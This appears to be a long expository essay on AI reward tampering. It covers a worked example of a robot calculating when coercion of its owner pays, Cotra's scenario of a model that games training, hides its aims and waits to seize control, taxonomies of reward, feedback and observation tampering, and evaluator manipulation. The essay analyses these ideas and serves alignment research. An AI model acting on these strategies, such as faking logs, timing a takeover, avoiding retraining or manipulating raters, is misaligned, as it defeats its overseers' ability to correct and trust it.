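In this invented example, a household robot has 100 days left. Honest work earns it an average reward of 0.6 a day, or 60 in total. It could instead spend the first day trying to seize the record collection, which earns nothing that day. If the attempt succeeds, the owner gives it the full reward of 1 on each of the remaining 99 days. If it fails, she locks the robot in a cupboard and it earns nothing more.

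With a chance of success p, the attempt has an expected return of 99p. It beats honest work when

99p > 60, that is, when p > 0.606…

The robot should therefore attempt coercion once its chance of success exceeds about 61%. If the owner were easier to please and honest work earned 0.9 a day, the threshold would be 90/99, or about 91%. At 0.99 a day, even coercion that was certain to succeed would earn only as much as honest work.

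The same objective can thus produce opposite behaviour. A clumsy robot with a 20% chance of successful coercion expects 19.8 from coercion and 60 from cleaning, so it cleans. A stronger robot with a 95% chance expects about 94 from coercion, so it takes the records. After months of reliable work, the clumsy robot's owner may conclude that its goals match hers, when it behaves well mostly because coercion would probably fail.

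Everitt and Hutter reach a similar conclusion from an inequality. When the agent's and designer's goals are on a common scale, the agent's usefulness to its designer is at least its success at its own goal minus the misalignment between the two goals. This minimum is very low for an agent with poor abilities and a badly chosen goal, but such an agent can still be useful. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter thought most AI systems were in that position, because limited intelligence and physical restrictions kept them from pushing their rewards to an extreme.

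In the example, the punishment for failure is already as severe as it can be, so the owner can't deter coercion by increasing it. A lighter punishment would make coercion much more attractive. If the owner forgave a failed attempt and let the robot go back to cleaning the next day, the robot would lose only one day's reward by failing, and coercion would increase its expected reward at any chance of success above about 1.5%.

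Severe punishment works best against small offences. Suppose the robot could tell a single lie that would earn it 1 on the first day and then return to honest work, but the owner would lock it up for good if she caught it. An undetected lie would raise its total from 60 to 60.4, so the lie would be worth telling only if the chance of getting away with it exceeded about 99.3%. Successful coercion earns a total of 99 and also puts the robot beyond punishment, so under the same penalty coercion is worthwhile at a 61% chance of success.

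The robot can also wait. Suppose its chance of success is 70% today but will be 95% on day 51, after it has learned the owner's habits. An attempt today has an expected return of 69.3, which already beats honest work, but cleaning for 50 days and then making the attempt has an expected return of 30 + 0.95 × 49 = 76.55. The robot will therefore clean for 50 days, during which it will behave just like a robot that never intends to take hostages. A robot that overestimated its chances would try too soon and reveal its intentions.

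The example treats success and failure as all or nothing and assumes that the robot knows its odds. Real odds are vaguer, and an agent unsure of them might prefer a guaranteed 60 to a gamble. The thresholds show which changes make coercion more or less attractive, but they aren't estimates of what any machine will do.

### Cotra's model that waits

Cotra's 2022 essay tells a longer story of the same kind. A company called Magma trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks, largely with human feedback. Magma races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only basic safety measures, such as correcting bad behaviour whenever it notices any. Cotra adopted these assumptions to see what would happen without special precautions. She did not claim they were true, and said she expected real development to be slower and more gradual.

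At first Alex works on Magma's own servers and has no direct access to the internet. It learns how Magma trains it and what its evaluators like. Cotra calls its strategy "playing the training game", which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible and ignoring people's intentions whenever doing so earns more reward. It tells white lies, slants its answers to suit an evaluator's politics and puts its effort into results that are easy to see. Cotra does not think this would be a catastrophe in itself, since employees, advertisers and politicians do similar things all the time. Alex also passes every safety test Magma can devise.

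Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to work on research. They make progress so quickly that the company's staff struggle to follow it, like someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of everything that happened up to 2022. Staff can no longer judge individual decisions, so rewards come to depend on rough signs such as whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

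In the invented example, the chance of a successful takeover is rising while the reward for honest work stays below the maximum. Magma can't close that gap by rating more generously, because training works only if Alex can always earn more for a better result, and because people sometimes give low ratings by mistake. Cotra concludes that the copies of Alex will eventually expect more reward from seizing control than from continuing to please people. They might take the evaluators hostage and make them enter high scores, or show Magma fake logs and reports while doing something different in the data centre. They might also use drugs, brain surgery or cult techniques to change what people believe.

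If Alex attempted a takeover too early and failed, Magma's simplest response would be to give it a large negative reward and train it on similar situations. Cotra thinks this would teach Alex to avoid anything that people could later punish. A takeover that left nobody able to change its rewards could not be punished, so the penalty might make Alex more patient without removing its incentive to take over.

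Alex would never have carried out a takeover in training, so it may not think of one afterwards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds with the example of a bear cub that performs tricks for fish. Once it is a full-grown grizzly, it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, although nobody ever rewarded it for doing so. An AI would need a good understanding of computers and machine learning to do the equivalent, and Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies are working to give their systems those skills. They also expect such an agent to hide its aims until it had a workable plan, since people would shut it down if they found out. The analogy shows that an agent can get a reward in a way it was never trained to, but a bear already wants fish for its own sake, and it is disputed whether a trained model wants reward in the same way.

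Another objection is that most people with ambitious goals do not steal or kill to achieve them, so a model might hold back out of something like conscience. Cotra replies that the copies of Alex would be almost completely controlled by people who did not share their values, and that humans in that position would not have to be psychopaths to rebel. She grants that Alex might avoid needless harm during a takeover, but thinks only an extreme kind of rule-following would lead it to leave people in charge. Her reply works only if Alex's values differ from those of its makers. She believes they probably would, because many different goals would have produced the same good behaviour in training, and nothing in the training would have favoured a wish to help people over other goals.

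Cotra said she was not certain of her conclusion and saw no obvious experiment that would settle it. If Alex misbehaved less and less as training went on, optimists could conclude that the safety methods were working, and pessimists that Alex had learned what the tests measured. The decisive test would be to give a model a real chance to take control and see whether it did, which nobody could do safely.

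## Tampering with the reward function, the feedback and the observations

The methods Cotra imagines for Alex's takeover, such as fake logs and drugs, interfere with the reward channel at different points. In the August 2019 first version of their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and Hutter distinguished three such points: the rule that determines the reward, the human data from which a machine learns the rule, and the information the rule is applied to.

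### Three unintended routes

Their running example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated agent moves one step at a time. The designers want the agent to push diamonds, and no rocks, into a goal area. In a causal influence diagram the intended route is

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

The agent's action A₁ changes the state of the board S₂, which determines the reward R₂.

Reward-function tampering means changing whatever decides the reward, so the influence runs through the rule in force, Θᴿ₂:

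A₁ → Θᴿ₂ → R₂

In one version of the board, two squares hold the numbers p and q, which set the pay for diamonds and rocks:

reward = p × (diamonds in the goal area) + q × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want p to be 1 and q to be −1, but the agent can flip either number by stepping on its square. Suppose the goal area holds one diamond and two rocks. With the intended numbers, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1. If the agent flips q to 1, the reward for the same objects is 3.

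Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, ran an experiment on a similar board, with a mechanism borrowed from the puzzle game Baba Is You, whose players change the rules by pushing words around. A standard reinforcement learner quickly found that it could push the reward word to make rocks earn reward, then collect the rocks, which outnumbered the diamonds. It earned more reward than an agent built not to tamper, but did much worse at collecting diamonds. The board was tiny and the designers had built in the loophole, so the result shows only that ordinary training will find such a loophole when it is easy to reach.

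When a person presses the reward buttons herself, she is the reward function, so changing her standards is the equivalent of stepping on the square.

Feedback tampering means improperly influencing the human data from which a reward model learns. The data, D₂, get their own place on the route:

A₁ → D₂ → R₂

The 2019 board includes an expert, who gives the right values for rocks and diamonds, and a fool, who gives both the value 1. If the reward model gives their feedback equal weight, an agent can get reward for rocks by visiting the fool, without changing any code. The people here are a source of training data, as the household robot's owner would be if she rated a few hundred chores and left the rest to a model.

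Observation tampering means corrupting the information on which the reward is based. Everitt and Hutter call it RF-input tampering, where RF stands for reward function. The route is

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂

where O₂ is what the reward function observes and Θᴼ₂ describes how the state of the world shows up in that observation. In the 2019 example, the agent and the reward function share a camera that sees only the agent's own square and the eight around it. By visiting a certain square, the agent can tape a little picture of a diamond to the lens. Once it has covered the whole view with fake diamonds, it walks to the goal area and collects.

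An agent has to be able to turn its head, so some change in what the camera shows is normal. The revised paper therefore defines tampering with observations by the features of the world that matter for the task. A robot that holds up a photograph of a clean kitchen has not altered the camera, but the image no longer shows whether the kitchen is clean. An agent can show a false picture to a human evaluator in the same way.

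The same act can be a different kind of tampering depending on how the robot is trained. Suppose the robot hangs that photograph in the kitchen doorway, where its owner stands to look. If she then presses the thumbs-up button and that press is the reward, the robot has tampered with an observation. If her rating instead becomes training data for a reward model that will later score the robot through the robot's own camera, the robot has tampered with feedback, because the reward model's input is still accurate.

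### The finer map of 2018

Everitt and Hutter made more distinctions in the 2018 report in which the vinyl records appear. For a person who gives the reward directly, they separated corruption of the reward signal, of the human, and of the human's observation. For an agent with a learned reward function, they added the training data, the reward model and the agent's own observations as targets.

The reward signal has its own category because an agent can bypass the judge. In one of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a program that maintains a computer system notices that a variable in memory tracks its own reward almost perfectly. It raises the variable far beyond its normal range and starts encrypting the system with a secret key so that nobody can lower it again. They note that a corrupted signal affects only the current reward, whereas a corrupted reward function may keep producing high reward.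 For example, a robot that has learned to bang the thumbs-up button on its head has to keep banging it to be rewarded, which is unnecessary once a robot has changed its owner's standards.

The 2018 method also involves checking whether the agent could change each part of the channel, and whether that part could be wrong or misleading even if left unchanged. A surveillance agent rewarded for seeing little crime could short-circuit its cameras, which would change the observation. A vacuum robot rewarded for seeing no dirt could point its camera at a clean patch of floor, which would mislead without altering the camera. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. In 2018 they classified this as an error in how the car observes the world, and in 2019 as tampering with the input.

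For learned reward functions, they then grouped corruption of the training data, the human and the human's observation as "data corruption", because each distorts what the reward model learns. The 2019 term "feedback tampering" covers nearly the same problems.

They also distinguished direct from indirect incentives to corrupt data. An agent has a direct incentive if its plan would look better or worse to it with different training data, even though its actions and observations stayed the same. An agent that visits the fool for his generous values has a direct incentive, while one that visits him because his square lies on the shortest path to the diamonds has only an indirect one. An indirect incentive can still do lasting harm if the fool's data teach the reward model to favour routes that pass him, since each visit then makes the next more likely.

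### The merger of 2021

Everitt and Hutter, with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna, revised the 2019 paper in March 2021 and reduced the kinds of tampering to two. They now counted feedback tampering as reward-function tampering, since in both cases the agent ends up with a reward function that it has influenced in an undesirable way. Their new definition starts from the conditions under which the designers expect the reward function in use to match the intended one, now or eventually. Usually these conditions require that the agent not change the code or interfere with the feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function when it influences that function by making one of these conditions fail.

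This definition also covers agents that avoid being corrected. On the revised board, the starting rule wrongly rewards the agent for rocks, and the agent gets the rule corrected by walking over the square where the user stands. The designers assume that the agent will not go round her. If it does, it keeps the wrong rule through its own actions, which the definition counts as tampering even though the agent has edited no code and falsified no feedback. A household robot that hid in the garage whenever its owner meant to retrain it would also be tampering. The merger also removes some pointless disputes over borderline cases, because flooding a reward model with fake ratings can produce exactly the same model as editing its parameters by hand.

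The 2021 revision makes the evaluator harder to see. In its main diagram, a single arrow from the agent's action to the reward function represents both an edited line of code and months of flattery. The feedback gets its own node only later, in the diagram for one remedy. The revision also replaces the examples of the leading question and the planted news with others, including a bug in a video game and a forged wireless update. The introduction keeps one example involving people, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". If that is true, and if the algorithms' intended task is to serve useful content, the revised paper counts it as tampering by systems that already exist.

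So the merged category is better for proving that an agent has no reason to alter its reward function by any route, but the 2019 division is more useful for understanding what might happen to the evaluators, because it separates the people who supply ratings from the code.

Under the 2021 definition, too, nobody can detect reward-function tampering from the agent's actions and rewards alone. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and which conditions the designers were relying on. This is fairly easy when the reward function is a program, but when it is a person, who is supposed to respond to the agent, it takes a separate account of what makes an influence improper.

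### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also exploit a flaw in the reward process, without changing the process, to collect reward its designers never meant to give. This is called reward gaming. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent that should have tried to win the race kept going in a small circle, hitting the same targets for points and crashing into other boats. In RoadRunner, where the player flees a pursuer, another agent let itself be killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one.

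Everitt and colleagues use "reward hacking" as the general term for both gaming and tampering. Some Super Mario environments have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by taking the right sequence of actions. An agent that used the bug to redefine the score would be tampering.

Designers can fix gaming by writing a better rule, though it may take several attempts. Everitt and Hutter describe a lift whose reward falls with the total time people spend waiting for it. The lift rushes to pick passengers up and never lets them out. When the designers also count travel time, it delivers its passengers but neglects the upper floors at busy times. Squaring the times makes it reasonably fair. A better rule doesn't prevent tampering, since the agent can replace that rule too.

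Everitt and Hutter class observation tampering as tampering, because the agent interferes with the information, and also as a special case of gaming, because the agent exploits an unchanged reward function. One way to tell it from ordinary gaming is to ask what reward the agent would have received if the observations had shown what happened. The boat's score would have been the same, because it really did hit those targets. The agent that taped up the camera would have received nothing if the goal area had been visible. The same question works for a human rater. If she likes confident answers and gives a high mark to one whose error is in plain sight, the agent has gamed her taste. If she would have marked the answer down but the agent hid the error from her, it has tampered with what she observes.

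### What people mean by "wireheading"

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains and let the rats switch on the current by pressing a button. The rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

AI researchers have since applied the word "wireheading" to nearly every point in the reward channel. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter called directly increasing the reward variable the "quintessential" wireheading problem, and described changes to the reward function as further opportunities for wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents modelled on AIXI, uses the word for taking control of the reward signal, the sensors or both. In its gridworld, one tile lets the agent alter its sensors so that every later observation carries the largest number the program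 can handle, roughly 10¹⁶. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, limited to tampering with the observation channel.

Other uses of "wireheading" extend to the evaluator. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concerns agents that learn what to value from evidence. It has a separate term, direct wireheading, for an agent that deludes itself to satisfy its goal, and contrasts this with an agent that shifts the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy, which resembles feedback tampering. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* uses "wireheading" for any case in which an agent intervenes in the provision of its own reward, which would include the robot with the vinyl records.

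The forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* proposes a narrower use of "wireheading", limited to direct tampering with the reward signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as overwriting the memory location where a computer stores the reward. The human equivalent is a drug that acts on the brain's dopamine system. The post classes virtual reality as input tampering, because the brain is unchanged but is shown a false world, and meditation as a person tampering with their own reward function.

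The term "wireheading" doesn't specify which part of the reward process an AI has tampered with, and the original rat experiment does little to clarify this. A rat's senses, its judgement of what is good and its reward signal are all in its head, and the electrode bypasses the first two. In an AI trained by people, these parts are in different places, some of them inside other people. The remedies differ for each part, which is a good reason to name the part instead.

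Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, classify wireheading by how far the agent is part of its own environment. Theoretical agents such as AIXI are separate from their environment and interact with it only through actions and observations. An embedded agent has no such clear boundary, and it can reason about its own parts and modify them. The paper starts from AIXI, describes a range of partially embedded agents, and identifies the wireheading opportunities these agents could exploit. Majha and colleagues conjecture that every misalignment between an agent's goals and its designer's is either wireheading or specification gaming (exploiting a badly written goal).

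Under one definition, an agent is vulnerable to wireheading if it would behave differently from an agent that is wholly outside the world and cannot alter its own parts. This fits a program that can edit the memory where its reward is stored, but it seems to leave out threats against an evaluator. AIXI cannot alter its own parts, but Hutter expected that an agent of its kind might still threaten its teachers.

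### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what idealized agents would do if they could choose what to observe. Their agents closely resemble AIXI, with two changes. Each has access to a "delusion box", which Hibbard writes as a function

d: O → O

The box replaces observations from the world before they reach the agent, using a function d whose program the agent supplies. The other change makes the agent's code part of the environment, which can read and overwrite it and so can damage or destroy the agent.

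They compared four agents. A reinforcement learner maximizes reward, a goal-seeker tries to reach some goal as quickly as possible, a prediction-seeker wants to predict its observations correctly, and a knowledge-seeker wants to end up with a history that it would have thought unlikely. For the knowledge-seeker, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = −ρ(h)

where ρ(h) is the probability that the agent assigned to h. A history with probability 0.5 is worth −0.5 and one with probability 0.001 is worth −0.001, so the agent prefers surprises.

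The reinforcement learner uses the box because it can give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step inside, while the average outside is lower. If the agent averaged 0.8 without the box and was 95% sure that the box existed, trying it would have an expected reward of about 0.95, even if a failed attempt earned nothing. The goal-seeker can use the box to show itself that it has reached its goal. The prediction-seeker prefers the box because the program it writes there is easier to predict than the world. Only the knowledge-seeker has a reason to stay outside. If no program it can write produces truly random output, it will eventually learn to predict anything it puts in the box, while an unpredictable world can keep surprising it.

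Ring and Orseau also concluded that, under reasonable circumstances, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose sole task is to survive. Once the box guarantees the maximum reward, the agent can lose reward only by ceasing to exist in its present form. The deluded agent is therefore more dangerous than it sounds, because it would still have a motive to stop anyone who might switch it off.

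Hibbard noted in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that Ring and Orseau's arguments have a formal style but are not complete proofs. He also thought their knowledge-seeking agent was too specialized to be a model for the AI agents people will want to build.

The knowledge-seeker is an extreme case, but more ordinary agents also need their observations. With fake diamonds taped over its lens, the agent on the 2019 board can't see where it is going, and Everitt and Hutter remark that it would do well to scout and memorize the path to the goal area first. In the diagram, arrows run from each observation to the agent's later decisions, so the agent has a reason to keep its observations informative.

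This restraint is partial at best. An agent that has learned everything it needs can blind itself without losing anything, as in the memorized path example. The restraint should be strongest in a changing world, where a robot has to keep seeing to find its charger.

It also depends on the agent and the reward function using the same observations. Everitt and Hutter write that when these are separate, nothing prevents the agent from completely manipulating the reward function's observations. A human evaluator looks with her own eyes, so the household robot can hang a photograph in her doorway and still see the kitchen through its own camera. The robot may fail to fool her if it doesn't know exactly what she sees, but this protection weakens as it learns her habits.

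### Sorting the hard cases

Everitt and Hutter moved several examples between 2018 and 2019.

| Case | Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | Everitt and Hutter, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| An AI submits feedback to itself | Corrupted training data | Feedback tampering |
| A drug makes the evaluator approve of anything | Influence on the human | Feedback tampering |
| False news appears in the evaluator's feed | Corrupted human observation | Feedback tampering |
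| A leading question gets a predictable answer | Misleading training data | Feedback tampering |
| A robot hand only seems to grasp an object | Misleading human observation | Observation tampering |

The clearest example of feedback tampering is an AI that submits feedback to itself. In the AItopia scenario, the citizens understand what is going on in their city as well as they did before, and they want the same things. They still submit ratings, but the AI's approval of its own actions gradually outweighs them. Only the feedback data is corrupted. If the citizens rewarded the AI directly, without a reward model, the equivalent would be an AI that pressed its own reward button.

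An evaluator who has taken the drug may see the burnt pan clearly and still approve of it, because the drug has corrupted her standard. Everitt and Hutter (2018) compared this to reprogramming a reward function, which is the right classification when her button presses are themselves the reward. If her presses instead train a reward model, drugging her is feedback tampering, and it may take effect more slowly because the training data could still include ratings she gave while sober.

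False news doesn't change the evaluator's standards, at least at first. She still wants a better world, and the stories the agent has planted in her feed lead her to believe she is getting one. If she gives the reward herself, this is observation tampering. The 2019 label fits an agent that learns its reward function from her opinions, since the planted stories then affect the reward only through the data she provides. A long enough run of false news could also change what she values, in which case the agent has altered her standards too.

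A robot that finds paper clips easier to make than pencils asks its supervisor a leading question about what to make, worded so that the answer will almost certainly be "paper clips". Nobody has lied or falsified anything, and the supervisor really did give that answer. In 2018 Everitt and Hutter attributed the problem partly to the reward model, because a better one would have taken into account that the question allowed only one likely answer and learned nothing from it. Feedback tampering is still the better description, since the robot chose the wording for the effect the answer would have on its reward. Unlike the robot that asked its owner about the windows, this one gains from a slanted question, because the answer determines what it will be rewarded for.

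The robot hand that only seemed to hold an object fits observation tampering as the 2021 revision defines it, even though it altered neither the camera nor the viewer. An object that looks held normally is held, but here it was not, and a viewer with a better angle would have withheld the reward. The case could also reasonably be called gaming, since the agent gave its raters what they rewarded. Feedback tampering would also fit, by the reasoning applied to the planted news, because the raters' comparisons were used to train a reward model.

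In another 2018 example, a reward model has learned from books that happiness is good but can't tell a real smile from a fake one. The agent persuades its supervisor that a smile painted on their face would make them look more attractive. The supervisor's opinion of the agent doesn't affect the outcome. This is observation tampering, like taping over a camera lens, because the agent has changed the reward model's input by changing the supervisor's face.

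Bribery is the hardest case to classify, because it changes neither the evaluator's judgement nor her view of the kitchen. She knows that the floor is dirty, but she takes the money and presses thumbs-up. The nearest case in the 2018 report is the threat to the vinyl records, which Everitt and Hutter attributed to a human inability to give the correct reward under pressure, by analogy with a badly written reward function. On that view, the robot exploits a flaw the evaluator already had, and bribery would be closer to gaming than to tampering. The 2021 definition suggests instead that bribery is tampering, because designers who let a person rate a robot assume that she will rate its work, and a payment makes that assumption false. Provided the designers' conditions include one against paying the evaluator, a bribe would be reward-function tampering if she gives the reward herself, and feedback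 tampering if her ratings train a model.

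## When influencing an evaluator counts as tampering

A household robot has to change its owner's mind sometimes to be useful. When it tells her that the milk has gone off or explains why it left a window open, her ratings change with what she learns. Bribes and threats are easy to condemn, but designers need a way to tell tampering from the informing, teaching and persuading that any useful agent does.

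The following cases help in comparing the answers that researchers have proposed. Suppose the owner marks the robot down for cleaning her marble worktop with soap instead of vinegar. The robot truthfully tells her that vinegar eats into marble, and she starts to approve of soap. On another evening, it compliments her taste in furniture just before she rates the vacuuming, and she presses thumbs-up. In a third case, a video service that earns reward from clicks leads its viewers, over two years, from a wide mix of subjects to the few they click on most reliably.

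The last case comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Training has taught the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, so instead it soothes her worries about her health. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and endorses what the assistant did.

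### What the designers expected

Everitt and Hutter's revised 2021 paper defines tampering by whether the agent broke a condition that the designers were relying on. Formally, the conditions are a set of permitted state-action pairs. In 2019 they described the idea more loosely, saying that an agent normally changes the world to match its objective, whereas tampering changes the objective to match the world.

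Under the looser description, even the advice about marble looks suspicious, because the robot changed its owner's standard to match what it was already doing. Under the later definition, the advice isn't tampering, because designers who have a human give the ratings normally expect her to listen to reasons. The compliment is tampering if the designers assumed that her rating would depend on the vacuuming, since it would have raised the rating just as much if the carpet had been filthy. But designers can't list every way of charming a person, and a condition as broad as "do not influence the rating improperly" leaves open which influences are improper.

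Under this definition, the video service may well not be tampering. Designers who check one state and one action at a time will find nothing wrong with any single recommendation, because the drift appears only over hundreds of them. They also may not mind the drift if their company profits from clicks. The definition identifies departures from the designers' plan, which may not serve the evaluator's interests.

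The definition needs conditions like Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests. If the designers meant the assistant to honour that instruction, it tampered, even though she was later grateful. If they meant the assistant to satisfy whatever she currently wanted, they have no clear grounds for complaint.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked what makes an AI system's influence manipulative when its designers did not intend it to manipulate anyone. They found that existing accounts draw on four features, but did not claim to have a final definition.

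- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This is not a claim that the system has a mind.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** on one account, the person would have been better off overall if the system had not acted.

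An incentive to manipulate is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, since an untrained system could in principle manipulate someone by chance, and a system with an incentive may not act on it. The criterion of intent is meant to separate accidents from systematic behaviour. One way to test for intent is to change how people respond and see whether the system adapts. For example, a robot that switched to praising its owner's cooking once she stopped responding to praise of her furniture would look as if it were planning.

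Carroll and Chan's team think manipulation probably has to be covert. If people know that someone is influencing them and meaningfully agree to it, they are being persuaded. If they know but do not agree, they are being coerced. By this standard, the robot that holds its owner's records hostage is coercing her rather than manipulating her, but it is certainly tampering with its reward. The criteria for manipulation therefore cover only part of what can go wrong with an evaluator.

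The advice about marble doesn't count as tampering because it is open and benefits her, even though the robot had an incentive to give it and may have planned to. Being true would not be enough, because true statements can mislead. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can tell him about recent crashes, all of them real, and leave him with a false idea of the danger.

The compliment is a less clear case, because she hears every word of it but may not know its purpose. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in chatbots, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. The compliment probably counts under that definition. If she recognises its purpose and enjoys it anyway, it no longer counts, but it still makes her rating depend less on the carpet. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*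 (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

Much of the video service's influence is covert, because few viewers understand how recommendations work. Harm is harder to judge, because whether viewers' new tastes are worse than their old ones is a matter of values. Some researchers avoid the question by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and Chan's team object that this would include a system that orders maths exercises to help pupils learn more, and such a system would be useless if it didn't influence them. Alice's case raises the same question of values, because she has probably harmed her health but no longer thinks it matters.

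### The evaluator without the agent

Another approach compares the evaluator's judgement with what it would have been without the agent's influence. Everitt and Hutter suggest imagining that the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy designed to affect the evaluator as little as possible, and using the judgement she would then have made as a guide to what she really wants. Designers can also build this idea into training. Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "natural reward evolution" for the way a person's evaluations would develop if the AI did nothing. By their definition, a policy influences someone if it changes the probabilities of that development at all, whether the influence is good or bad.

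Comparing the owner's judgement with the one she would have made without the robot's influence gives the right result for the compliment, since she would have judged the carpet by its condition. It gives the wrong result for the marble, because she would have gone on believing that vinegar was safe to use, so the baseline favours ruining the worktop. Designers could instead ask what she would approve of if her beliefs were correct, but then someone has to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easy for marble but hard for politics.

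For the video service, nobody can say exactly what "without the agent" means. The viewer might have seen videos in random order, in order of publication, on a rival's site, or not at all, and each alternative would have shaped tastes differently. People also change without any AI, sometimes for the worse. Alice might have gone back to fast food on her own. The comparison would then count the burgers as her natural choice and leave out the request she made to guard against this.

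### Whose judgement counts when people change

Carroll and Foote's team built a formal model to find out whether some rule for choosing among a person's past, present and future judgements would avoid these problems. An ordinary reinforcement learning problem has one reward function. Theirs, a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, has one for each "cognitive state" θ, meaning everything about a person that affects her evaluations, including beliefs and moods. The AI's action a can change both the world and the person, with probabilities

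T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next state of the world and the next cognitive state. The reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step is R_θ(s, a, s′). A person in a different cognitive state may give the same step a different reward.

In one example, an AI can either show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob or do nothing. Bob initially values the AI doing nothing at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, who values being shown a conspiracy theory at 100 and the AI doing nothing at −100. If the AI stops showing them, he returns to his original values.

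Suppose each step is scored by Bob's evaluation at that time. Over H steps, showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and doing nothing earns 10H. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 versus 0), but the conspiracy theories earn more over three (100 versus 30), so an AI that plans that far ahead will convert him. The paper also proves a more general result for simple models in which the AI can make one permanent change to a person. If the changed person would give a higher average reward in the long run than the unchanged person could, an AI that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to make the change.

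Carroll and Foote's team compared eight rules, which they call notions of alignment.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The AI converts Bob if it plans three or more steps ahead |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI converts Bob even if it acts only once |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a believer, the AI keeps him one |
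| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her evaluations develop | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with no planning ahead | The AI offers clickbait that costs it the user's trust later |
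| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, none of which may fare worse than if the AI did nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

A less obvious fault of initial reward is that an AI can ignore a person's future preferences and still change them by giving the person what they first asked for. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial wishes encourages him to write and keeps encouraging him after he has become miserable.

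ParetoUD, the team's own proposal, is named for unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that every version of the person likes at least as well as inaction, it looks for one that can't be made better for one version without becoming worse for another. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. If the AI shows him k conspiracy theories in H steps, his original self values the result at 10H − 110k, which is below the 10H of inaction whenever k is more than zero.

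The team conclude that all eight rules either err towards undesirable influence or are overly averse to risk. Their examples are small invented cases, which show that a rule can fail but not that it usually does. The team see nothing wrong with privileging one version of a person if the designers have picked a version that leads to good behaviour, but they argue that picking it requires a moral judgement, not just mathematics.

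Their best argument for this involves Diana, who is tired and on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired she does not want nudges, but once energized she is glad of them and thinks the AI should nudge her even when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule that works only from the numbers can do both. One could object that a more complete model would include whatever makes the two cases different. Carroll and Foote's team accept that their argument relies partly on the model being incomplete, but doubt that designers could collect all the morally relevant facts from people in practice.

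### If the evaluator ends up content

Perhaps nothing went wrong in either case, since Bob and Diana both end up glad. This reply has some merit. People who learn to love opera judge the change by standards they acquired while learning, and refusing to count such judgements would mean condemning much of education. Counting them also means designers do not have to decide for Alice what she ought to want.

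The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic counter-example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined an experience machine that could stimulate your brain through electrodes so that you felt you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. You would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought people had good reasons not to plug in, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he was right, Alice's contentment does not prove that her assistant served her well, since people in the machine would be content too.

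Reluctance to plug into Nozick's experience machine may come partly from attachment to the life one already has, and someone who believes that only experience matters can accept the machine. But even for that person, the defence that manipulation is harmless if it leaves the evaluator happy has a weakness, because evaluators often judge on behalf of others. If a nurse rates medical advice for a hospital and an AI charms her into approving bad advice, she may be happy, but the patients are no safer. The defence works best for someone rating a service that mainly affects herself, such as a viewer choosing what to watch.

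### Recommender systems

A recommender system picks posts, videos or products for each user, and usually learns from clicks, likes or viewing time. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, examined whether such a system would learn to change its users' opinions so that they clicked more. They call user tampering "learnable" if changing those opinions would raise the system's expected reward. A system "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

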